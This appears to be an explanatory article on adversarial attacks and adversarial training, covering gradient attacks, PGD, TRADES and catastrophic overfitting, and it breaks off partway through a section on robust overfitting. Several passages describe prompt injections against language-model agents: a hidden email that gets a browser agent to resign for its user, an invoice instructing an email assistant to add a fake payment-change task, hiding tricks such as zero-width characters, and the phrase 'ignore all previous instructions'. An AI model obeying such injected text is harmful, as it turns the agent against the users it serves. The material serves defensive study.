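# Adversarial training as the standard defence against adversarial attacks, and the case for not deploying machine learning where attackers are strong

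## Adversarial attacks and the ways of answering them

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning system fail by giving it an input designed for that purpose. The attacker doesn't need a stolen password or a bug in the code, because the input, such as a picture, a file or a paragraph of text, arrives through the same channel as everyone else's. Researchers demonstrated such attacks on spam filters in 2004 and on deep neural networks in 2013. The standard defence today is adversarial training, in which the developer generates attacks against the model during training and teaches it to respond to them correctly. This helps, but it leaves models far from safe, and people disagree about what the owner of a system should do then.

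In the best-known attack on an image classifier, described in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixels in a photograph of a panda by the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The photograph looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories, changed its answer from "panda" to "gibbon".

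To find the right shift they used the gradient, the quantity that also guides training. A network's training cost, J, is a number that rises as its answers get worse. The gradient of J with respect to the image shows, for each pixel, whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would push the cost up. The attack moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction is worse for the model:

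η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and η the change that the attacker adds. The attack requires only one gradient calculation per image. Goodfellow and his co-authors named it the fast gradient sign method.

Attacks on language-model agents can look much more like ordinary fraud. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one against Atlas, a web browser in which a language model can view pages, click and type on the user's behalf. The attacker sends the user an email containing instructions to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent finds the email, treats its instructions as legitimate, and resigns on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply. The attack was a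 demonstration. OpenAI found the exploit with its own automated attacker, a language model trained to look for such weaknesses, and used it to strengthen the product.

### What the terms mean

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model get it wrong, such as the altered panda. Early papers used the term only for changes too small to see, but its use has widened. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, argues that the definition should depend on the attacker's intent, not on whether the change is small or the attack succeeds. If only successful attempts counted, a model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and nobody could measure whether a defence helped.

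Most research nonetheless limits the size of the change, because the limit makes experiments possible. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training* (2024), write the limit as ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where δ is the change and ‖δ‖ₚ is a measure of its size. A common choice of measure is the maximum norm, under which no pixel may change by more than ε. If the budget is small enough, an altered image of a panda certainly still shows a panda, so the experimenter can reuse the original label instead of paying someone to look at every attacked image. Goodfellow calls this contest a toy game, useful for basic research, and warns against mistaking it for a description of real attackers.

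The budget makes even less sense for some other kinds of input. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found that changing thirteen bytes of a malicious file was enough to get it past a model in Gmail's malware filter in 90% of cases. But they point out that a file with a thousand changed bytes is just as good for the attacker, as long as it still does its damage. They use the number of changed bytes to measure how hard the attack is, not to limit what an attacker would do.

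A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs it gets right. Its robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when someone attacks each input within the budget. The two can differ widely. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) trained a standard model, one that had seen no adversarial examples, to a clean accuracy of 95% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They also attacked a network that other researchers had trained adversarially. When they changed each pixel by up to about 3% of its range, the network's robust accuracy was 47%.

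Robust accuracy is also less certain than clean accuracy, because it is measured against particular attacks and a better attack can only lower it. The 47% is therefore an upper bound on that network's accuracy under attack at this budget.

In a prompt injection, a language model follows instructions hidden in content it reads, against its user's wishes, as in the example of the resignation email. A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The user is therefore the attacker in a jailbreak, but usually the victim in a prompt injection. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "prompt injection" more broadly and calls the hidden-email kind "indirect". Neither attack has a natural ε, because the attacker can write anything, so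 researchers usually report an attack success rate instead, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

Pixel attacks still work, and many language models now accept images. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered pictures so that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2 answered as if they had received different ones. In one case, the user's picture showed a drug that causes birth defects, and the model answered that it was safe in pregnancy. Across six models, attacks that swapped a person's identity or got sexual content past a filter succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time. The researchers had no access to the inner workings of these systems. They used techniques from the 2010s to design pictures that fooled freely available models, and relied on the same pictures fooling the other systems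 too. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't stop these attacks, because the request looks harmless and the model gives a proper answer about the wrong picture.

The attacks described so far target a finished model in use. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. This requires getting material into the training set, whereas someone attacking a deployed model may need only to submit an input, as any user can, or leave one where the model will process it. The two kinds of attack can overlap. In a backdoor attack, for example, poisoned training data teach the model to misbehave whenever a chosen pattern appears in its input. Adversarial training is a defence against attacks on the finished model, and poisoning requires separate defences.

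### How adversarial training became the default

Research on adversarial attacks began before 2014, the year in which many accounts start. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of the field by Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), calls that starting date a widespread misconception. In 2004, two groups showed that spammers could get past filters by making small changes to their messages, such as adding words typical of legitimate mail. Vassilev and colleagues go back further, to theoretical work from 1988. Specialists in image recognition paid little attention. Goodfellow recalls that until about 2013, their models made so many mistakes on ordinary pictures that mistakes on adversarial ones did not stand out.

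*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". Szegedy and his co-authors took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give that label. They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of pictures, changes that are hard to see led a network to label every picture "ostrich". A group around Battista Biggio independently found a similar gradient-based attack in the same year.

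Two further results showed why this mattered in practice. First, random noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits barely readable still left a network right about half the time, whereas adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. So the direction of a change matters far more than its size, and testing a model on noisy inputs reveals little about how it will fare against an attacker. Second, adversarial examples built for one network also fooled others, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair, and a relatively large share fooled networks trained on entirely separate data. An attacker can therefore practise on a substitute, as Zhang and colleagues did thirteen years later.

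Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such tiny changes work because neural networks behave linearly enough to share a weakness of linear models, whereas many had suspected that deep networks were too irregular and nonlinear. A simple linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have an average magnitude of m, the total rises by ε·m·n. Each change is too small to notice, but the total grows with n, and an image has many thousands of inputs.

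The explanation suggested the one-step attack used on the panda. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into training in a preliminary trial on handwritten digits, mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary images, but their search was too slow for wider use. The one-step attack was fast enough for Goodfellow and colleagues to generate new adversarial examples against the model as it trained. On the same digits, the model's error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its errors on clean images fell slightly. The model was still highly confident when it was wrong, and attacks that used more computation than the one-step method could break it.

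In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks against a stronger attack that takes many small steps, and this became the standard form of adversarial training. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they tried.

Adversarial training became the default defence, despite its figure of 46%, because competing defences did badly when tested. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, all of which claimed to hold against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven only made the gradient hard for an attacker to follow. Under attacks that worked around this, six of the seven dropped to 9% accuracy or lower, and the seventh, tested on the much easier task of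 recognising digits, dropped to 55%. The other two defences were both versions of adversarial training, although one of them kept only 15% accuracy. Other tests had similar results. Vassilev and colleagues list one that got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated thirteen published defences.

Adversarial training thus became the standard defence largely because it held up when rival defences were broken, and its reputation has lasted. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) calls it the most reliable defence. Vassilev and colleagues are more reserved, naming it as one of three approaches that have proved resilient. The other two are randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most likely answer, and formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that no permitted change to the input will alter the output. All three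 have drawbacks. Adversarial training is also now used well beyond image classifiers. By December 2025, OpenAI had given all Atlas users a browser agent trained against the prompt injections that OpenAI's automated attacker had found.

### Three answers to an attack

One way to defend a system that will be attacked is to harden the model, and most of the research has gone into this. The main tool is adversarial training, and the aim is to make successful attacks rarer and harder to carry out. Hardening doesn't change what the model is used for or what it is allowed to do.

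Another answer is to assume that some attacks will succeed and design the system so that a fooled model does little harm. OpenAI recommends that Atlas users keep the agent logged out of their accounts when a task allows it, and the agent is meant to ask for confirmation before it sends an email or completes a purchase. For Gmail's filter, Nasr and colleagues would similarly settle for a model that is no longer the weakest part of the system, even if it can still be fooled.

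Another option is not to deploy the system. Those who favour this treat attacks as foreseeable misuse, which developers should list as a "misuse case" alongside the system's intended uses. They conclude that nobody should deploy the system where attackers are strong and the remaining risk is too high. In the general press, Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI's admission about prompt injections raised doubts about whether agents can ever operate safely across the open web.

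These answers can be combined. Atlas already pairs adversarial training with limits on what the agent does unasked, and a company could harden an agent, let it summarise web pages, and still refuse to connect it to a bank account. Few people object to hardening itself. The dispute is over whether, when hardening leaves too much risk for the application, redesign can reduce that risk enough or the system should not run at all. Vassilev and colleagues decline to say how much risk is acceptable because it depends on the application, so the decision is left to whoever deploys the system.

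## Describing the attacker before choosing a defence

How much protection a system needs depends on who will attack it, so whoever is responsible for the system should describe the attacker in writing before choosing a defence. Security engineers call this description a threat model. It covers what the attacker wants, what they know, what they can change and how often they can try. It should also cover what would happen to them if they were caught, because an attacker who faces serious consequences won't use every attempt available.

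### The parts of a threat model

Attackers usually have a goal beyond fooling a model. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match, for example, wants people to watch it, and has to get past the site's copyright detector to do that. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish targeted attacks, which need one particular wrong answer, from untargeted attacks such as this one, where any wrong answer will do. They also point out that some attackers don't need a wrong answer at all. To make self-driving cars miss a stop sign, an attacker could work out a subtle pattern of stickers, but knocking the sign over takes no expertise and works in any light, however robust the classifier is.

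Researchers usually call an attacker "white-box" if they can see inside the model and "black-box" if they can only submit inputs and look at the results. These labels are too vague for a threat model. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found that white-box attackers have the training data in some papers but not in others. Black-box attackers have no substitute data in one paper and already own a similar model to practise on in another. It is safer to list what the attacker has. An attacker may not even see a result. For example, Facebook's spam detector combines several layers of checks and doesn't respond at once, so a spammer may not know what gave them away or whether machine learning was involved.

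The number of attempts an attacker gets can matter as much as what they know about the model. Gilmer and colleagues attacked a digit classifier, which Mądry's group had trained adversarially, by drawing a line across each image at a random angle. They used no information about how the network worked, and typically needed six tries to get a wrong answer. Six tries are little obstacle to an attacker who can query a model freely, but a social media site might ban a user after the first prohibited upload, which helps only if new accounts are hard to get.

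It also matters whether the attacker or the defender commits first. If attackers settle on a method first, the defender can collect examples and train on them. If the defender has to commit to a model first, attackers can adapt to it. Spam filtering alternates between these two situations over years.

The risk of getting caught can also affect which attack someone chooses. A driver could print an adversarial pattern on a licence plate to avoid speeding tickets, but people can review the camera's photographs, so a misread plate may only draw attention to the driver. Gilmer and colleagues expect such a driver to prefer a spray that makes the plate unreadable to people as well.

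Attacks also take time and skill. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed team's approach.

The description should also include what the owner could lose. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give the example of a lender. If its model mistakenly approves a bad loan, the courts may help the lender recover the money, but a fraudster may already have moved it to a country that won't cooperate.

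### What the attacker can change

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by the inputs they are free to submit:

| What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|
| Change a given input so slightly that nobody could notice | They found no convincing example |
| Change a given input in any way that preserves its content | Cropping or re-filming a boxing match to evade a copyright detector |
| Submit anything that a person would take for a genuine input | Wearing a disguise to get past face-recognition cameras and the guards beside them |
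| Submit anything that carries a required payload | Sending spam or malware |
| Submit anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Most research on defences fits this list badly. In well over fifty papers, Gilmer and colleagues found essentially the same game: the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it by no more than ε. This game is closest to the first row of the table, for which they could find no real product or service. Attackers often benefit from being inconspicuous, because they may go unnoticed for longer. But if they can't make an invisible change, they can make a visible one or start from a different input. ε is also a poor measure of visibility, since shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but usually counts as a large change.

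A defence built for this game can fail completely outside it. At the time, nobody had broken the Mądry group's digit classifier within its perturbation budget. When Gilmer and colleagues altered the background pixels without that limit, leaving the digits easy to read, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%.

They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs unchanged and hopes the model gets one wrong. Many defences reduce clean accuracy, which makes this attack easier.

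The main reply is that the small-perturbation game is a minimal test. An attacker who can make any change can also make a tiny one, so a model that fails against tiny changes will fail against any attacker with the same knowledge and more freedom. The test can therefore show that a model is insecure, but it can't prove that a model is secure. This argument holds if the attacker can make those tiny changes in practice, but it doesn't follow that every system should be trained to pass. The owner may have cheaper ways to stop the attacker, and a model that loses clean accuracy in order to pass may do worse against the attackers it faces in use.

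Goodfellow, a co-author of the Gilmer paper, disagrees with part of it. In a section under his own name, he argues that the number of errors a model makes matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. The fast gradient sign method causes an error almost every time on most undefended models, while ordinary inputs cause errors less often. He would weigh clean accuracy against robust accuracy according to the conditions expected in use, including how often attackers are present.

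### Attacks as foreseeable misuse

Software engineers have a method for considering attackers when they design a system. A "use case" describes how someone gets something useful from the system, such as a customer withdrawing cash. In 2000 the researchers Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl proposed also writing "misuse cases", which describe how someone could use the system to cause harm. In their diagrams, use cases are white ovals and misuse cases are black ones. Arrows show which uses each misuse threatens and which added functions would reduce the threat.

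The method works in rounds. Suppose the use case is "the assistant summarises my email". A misuse case might be "a stranger puts instructions to the assistant in an email". The designers respond by making the assistant ask for confirmation before it sends anything. They then look for ways to abuse this confirmation step and might add "the attacker triggers so many requests that the user stops reading them". Each round produces requirements that someone can build and test.

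Product safety has a related idea, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use that the supplier didn't intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour, such as standing on a chair to reach a shelf. The European Union's AI Act contains a similar definition. The typical misuser in product safety is careless or in a hurry, whereas Sindre and Opdahl's is often hostile. "Foreseeable misuse" isn't an established term in research on adversarial attacks, but as a description it fits in at least one respect, because anyone who runs a spam filter knows that spammers will try to get round it.

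Calling prompt injection misuse doesn't settle what should be done about it. An engineer may mean that the assistant has to withstand it, much as a bridge has to withstand overloaded lorries. A manager may mean that the company should restrict what the assistant is used for, or not offer it. A lawyer may mean that the attacker broke the terms of service and is to blame. The lawyer may be right, but blaming the attacker doesn't undo the harm if the assistant has already sent a user's resignation.

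A misuse case commits the designers only to taking the attack into account. To justify not deploying the system, someone also has to show that no affordable design would reduce the risk enough.

### How real attackers behave

Most published attacks on classifiers rely on gradients, but there is little evidence that criminals use them. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by gradient-based adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. When the researchers closely examined a small subset of the others, they found simple tricks that have been known for decades.

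*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect network intruders. Outsiders can't see such a model's gradients and usually can't query it, so changes that require no knowledge of the model are the more practical attack.

This evidence is limited because a successful attack may leave no trace of how it was designed. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that some attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it. Attackers can also find adversarial examples without computing gradients. Nasr and colleagues suggest that someone attacking Gmail's malware filter could make random changes to a file, keep whichever works best and repeat.

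Prompt injection requires only writing, not mathematics, and is already used outside the laboratory. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. About 80% came from the sites' own operators. Cases from two other search services brought the total to 15,387. The most common aim was to disrupt AI systems reading the page, for example by making them output random numbers. Thousands more injections told AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, or tried to make bots reveal themselves. Only 13 tried to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions. Much of this looks like website owners trying to prevent unwanted data collection rather than crime.

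The researchers then gave pages containing 100 of these injections to 13 models and asked for summaries. Small models followed the injection in 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text, which removes the formatting that shows a passage is hidden. Closed-source models followed it in 0.6% of trials across all formats. In six trials, a model flagged the injection but still followed it. The low rates are only mildly reassuring, because most of the injections were crude variations on "ignore all previous instructions", and a model has little chance to do damage when summarising a page.

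Google ran a similar search and found mostly pranks, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep AI agents away. The few attempts to steal data were unsophisticated. But malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects them to become more common and more sophisticated.

Both searches used an archive of public web pages, so they missed private email and most social media. They could also miss a page that shows its injection only to AI agents. Other reports from 2026 suggest that criminals are interested:

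- Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported its first case of an injection used to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements.
- For *OllamaDrama* (2026), researchers put unprotected language-model servers online as decoys. Intruders tried to get passwords and keys out of them by prompt injection as well as by conventional hacking.
- Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals are developing tools for attacking AI agents this way.

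None of these reports shows how often such attacks succeed. For now, it seems reasonable to expect many simple attacks and few sophisticated ones, though this may change.

### A malware detector

Suppose a company scans email attachments with a model that labels each file harmless or malicious. The attacker wants a working malicious program to reach an employee's computer. They probably can't see the company's model, but they may be able to buy or download similar detectors and practise on those.

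Malware authors can change almost anything about a file as long as the program still does its job. They already encrypt the harmful part and randomise the code that unlocks it, so that each copy looks different. They also start from their own program, not a random sample from the defender's collection. As with Gmail's filter, a perturbation budget would assume a limit that attackers don't face.

The attacker can test a file in private as often as they like, then send it to thousands of people. They lose little if the file is blocked, although the defender gains a new example to train on. Prosecution would be more serious, but is perhaps unlikely for someone working from abroad.

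Training the detector to withstand a handful of changed bytes would not be enough against this attacker. A realistic test would let the attacker rewrite the program freely, then check that it still runs. The description also suggests a modest role for the detector. According to Gilmer and colleagues, companies often assume that a motivated attacker can fool such a detector, so they use it against known malware from unsophisticated attackers, or to send suspicious files to the right human expert. A detector can also be worth having if it relies on features that are hard for the attacker to change.

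### An email agent that reads strangers' messages

Suppose an assistant reads a user's inbox, summarises it, drafts replies and can send them. Anyone who knows the user's address can send text to the model. The attacker may want the assistant to forward private messages, or may only want help in deceiving the user. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports on real examples found by Barracuda, an email security company. In one, attackers hid instructions in an invoice for the assistant to add a fake priority task to its summary, which was to change the supplier's payment details. The assistant didn't need to be able to make payments, because an employee who trusted the summary could send the money.

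The attacker doesn't know what else is in the inbox, but can probably sign up for the same assistant and test attacks on it. They control every word of their own email, but not the user's request or the developer's instructions. The injection doesn't have to look innocent, since the user may never see it. Barracuda found instructions in invisible text, comments in the email's code, encoded data and zero-width characters. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that some attacks may work without any input from the user.

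Each attempt costs an attacker nearly nothing. *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, 2026) describes more than a million phishing emails that used added text to mislead AI-based filters, much as spammers did in 2004. At that volume, an injection that worked once in a thousand attempts would succeed about a thousand times. An attacker who is caught loses little more than a sending address, which may not even be their own. One email that Barracuda analysed was sent from a public-sector domain but appeared to come from the recipient's own mailbox.

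Even if attacks on this agent rarely succeed, its owner cannot call it safe without knowing how many strangers can write to it and what it can read, send or recommend after an attack succeeds.

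## Adversarial training step by step

An owner who has described the attacker and decided to harden the model needs to know what adversarial training involves, how it can go wrong and how much computing it takes. Researchers answered these questions using image classifiers and a perturbation budget. Few real attackers keep to such a budget, but the training requires a set of permitted changes, and a budget is easy to compute with.

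### The objective

Ordinary training searches for model parameters that make the average loss on the training data low. Adversarial training searches for parameters that keep the average loss low even after someone has changed every input in the most damaging way the rules permit. Mądry and colleagues write the goal like this:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_δ∈S L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

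- x, y and θ are the input, its correct label and the model's parameters (its weights), as in the formula for the attack on the panda. L is the loss, written J there.
- δ is the change to the input, and S is the set of all changes that the threat model permits, such as those within a budget of ε per pixel.
- "max" picks the permitted change that gives the highest loss for this input and these parameters.
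- E takes the average over pairs (x, y) from D, the distribution of data that the model will meet in use. Nobody has D itself, so in practice the average runs over the training set.
- "min" picks the parameters for which this average of worst cases is lowest.

If S contains only "no change", the formula describes ordinary training. The formula is attractive because a model that brought this loss near zero would resist every change in S, including changes that no attacker has tried yet. The "max" is hard to compute because a deep network's loss rises and falls irregularly as the input changes. For a large network, there is no practical way to find the worst δ exactly, so training uses an approximation.

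### Finding a damaging change

The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The attack climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be a better name.) It repeats this step:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_t, y)) )

Here x_t is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The expression inside the outer brackets is the fast gradient sign method, with the small step α in place of the whole budget ε. The projection, Π, then moves any pixel that has gone over the budget back to the nearest permitted value. The attack usually starts at a random point within the budget, not at the original image.

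For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and took seven steps of size 2. For handwritten digits, they allowed a change of up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, and took 40 steps of size 0.01. In both cases the steps add up to more than the allowed change, so the attack can get from the original image to the edge of the permitted region and still correct its direction on the way.

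"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tests whether projected gradient descent (PGD) gets close to the true maximum loss by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many altered images that were far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The paper conjectures that a network trained to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. The experiment supports this, but it can't rule out a rare, much more damaging change that gradients don't lead to.

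### The training loop

With PGD as the attack, training goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training examples, for instance 128 images with their labels.
2. Keep the model's weights fixed and run K steps of PGD on each image.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels, and adjust the weights to reduce it.
4. Discard the altered images and go on to the next batch.

Training discards the adversarial examples after each update because they were the worst cases for the old weights. Different changes to the inputs may do more damage to the updated model, so the attack has to start again.

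It is not obvious that the third step should work, because it adjusts the weights for one particular δ, and the worst δ changes when the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, says that if the attack finds the exact maximum and the loss is smooth enough, the gradient at that worst input also gives a direction for changing the weights that reduces the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues used the theorem as a guide and found that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

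The network also has to be large enough. Adversarial training requires a more complicated boundary than ordinary training, because the whole box of permitted changes around each training image must fall on the correct side, not just the image itself. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label, although networks of the same size could learn the ordinary task.

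### One step worked by hand

A linear classifier with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Its score is the weighted sum of the inputs, and it outputs +1 if the score is positive and −1 if the score is negative. Suppose the weights are (1, −2), the input is (0.5, 0.1) and the correct label is +1. The score is 1 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.30, so the output is correct.

Now suppose an attacker can change each input by up to 0.15. To lower the score, the attacker reduces the first input, which has a positive weight, and raises the second, which has a negative one. The worst input is therefore (0.35, 0.25), with a score of 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15, and the answer is wrong. Starting from the original input, PGD with steps of 0.05 would reach this point in three steps, with scores of 0.15, 0.00 and −0.15. A fourth step would exceed the 0.15 limit, and the projection would undo it.

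The update uses the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−ys)), where s is the score and y the label. For the label +1, its gradient with respect to the weights is −x′ / (1 + e^s), where x′ is the altered input. At s = −0.15 the factor 1 / (1 + e^s) is about 0.537. With a learning rate of 1, the new weights are

(1, −2) + 0.537 × (0.35, 0.25) ≈ (1.19, −1.87)

The clean score rises to 0.41. The worst input is still (0.35, 0.25), and its score rises to −0.05, which is still wrong. A second step corrects it. For comparison, the table also shows ordinary training, which computes the same kind of update on the unaltered input.

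| | Weights | Clean score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1.00, −2.00) | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| One adversarial step | (1.19, −1.87) | 0.41 | −0.05 |
| Two adversarial steps | (1.37, −1.74) | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| One ordinary step | (1.21, −1.96) | 0.41 | −0.06 |
| Two ordinary steps | (1.41, −1.92) | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The clean scores are almost identical, but the second weight differs. It is the attacker's best target because it is the largest. Adversarial training shrinks it by 0.26 in two steps, while ordinary training shrinks it by 0.08. The attacker can lower the score by 0.15 times the sum of the weights' sizes, and this sum grows more slowly under adversarial training.

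With one example and two inputs, ordinary training reaches the same result, because it only has to raise the score. With thousands of pixels, the two methods give very different results. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained on handwritten digits with ordinary training got 99.2% of clean test images right, but only 6.4% after a single-step attack.

The linear classifier in this example is also unusually easy to attack. Its gradient points in the same direction everywhere, so one large step finds the worst input as reliably as many small ones. In a deep network, the gradient can change direction within the perturbation budget, so PGD recomputes it after every step.

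### TRADES: choosing between clean and robust loss

The min-max objective includes only the loss on altered images and gives the trainer no direct control over how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a method that adds this control.

A model can fail on an attacked input because it would have got the original wrong anyway. It can also get the original right but fail because the input lies so close to the decision boundary that a permitted change pushes it across. The robust error rate is the sum of these two rates, and TRADES has a term for each:

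min_θ E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_x′ L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the model's output for the original image and f(x′) is its output for an altered image within the budget. The clean term, L(f(x), y), is the ordinary training loss. The stability term, L(f(x), f(x′)), measures how far an attack can move the output, whether or not the original output was correct. The weight 1/λ sets how much the stability term counts.

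In practice, the stability term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ (*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, 2020). PGD then searches for the change to the image that moves the output furthest from its original value. It must start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because at the image itself the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

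The two terms can differ greatly in size. Before any training, the linear classifier above gives the correct label a probability of 57% on the original input and 46% on the worst one. Its clean term is 0.55, but its stability term is about 0.025. A weight of 6, one of the two that Zhang, Yu and colleagues used in their main experiments, would raise the stability term's contribution to 0.15.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 27% to 45% and reduced clean accuracy by 4 percentage points. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only 6 more points of robust accuracy and reduced clean accuracy by another 5. On handwritten digits, clean accuracy hardly changed. So each point of robust accuracy may require giving up little clean accuracy at first and much more later. How far to raise the weight depends on how often the owner expects attacks.

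### Single-step training and its sudden collapse

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attack, so using a one-step attack reduces it. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014, but their models failed against stronger attacks, and researchers dismissed the approach for years.

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that single-step adversarial training could work after all. The method started each perturbation at a random point within the budget, took one step of 1.25 times the budget, and clipped the result back to the budget. On CIFAR-10, the trained network reached 46% robust accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts, about the same as Mądry and colleagues had reported for training with seven steps.

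But robust accuracy was 0.00% when they made small changes to this recipe, such as leaving out the random start or taking a step twice the size of the budget. They called this failure catastrophic overfitting. The network overfits to the weak attack used in training and loses its resistance to all stronger ones.

The collapse is easy to miss when tracking only accuracy against the single-step attack used in training, because that accuracy rises sharply on both training and test images. At the same time, accuracy against PGD drops to about zero within one or a few epochs (passes through the training data). In a run plotted in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), this happened around epoch 13.

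Wong and colleagues blamed a lack of variety in the attacks. Without a random start, a single full-size step changes almost every pixel by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes and learns to resist only full-size ones. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the damaging changes tended to lie between zero and ε, whereas on a healthy network they were mostly close to ε.

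In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko (2020) disputed that the random start prevents the collapse, arguing that it helps mainly by making the changes smaller on average. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) provide some support for this in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. When they trained for longer with the step size they had recommended earlier, the collapse came back despite the random start, and they had to use a smaller step.

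Andriushchenko's remedy, GradAlign, penalizes the network when the gradient points in different directions at different places within the budget. If the gradients line up, the network behaves more like the linear classifier above, for which one step is enough. This made single-step training usable with larger budgets.

Researchers are still discussing the cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links the collapse to the loss of features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, with the single-step change acting as the trigger. *SORA* (2026) lists remedies that add noise, penalise abnormal adversarial examples or adapt the step size during training.

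The collapse is much easier to detect than to explain. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images at the end of each epoch, and stopped training when accuracy against the attack suddenly dropped. This gave 39% robust accuracy for the run without a random start and 40% for the run with the oversized step. But these networks had trained for less time, and their clean accuracy was only 71%, compared with 84% for the recipe that worked.

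### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Training with many attack steps makes a sudden collapse less likely, but it has another problem that develops more slowly. In ordinary deep learning, people often train for as long as they can, because accuracy on new data usually keeps improving or at least holds steady. Rice and colleagues found that this isn't true of adversarial training.

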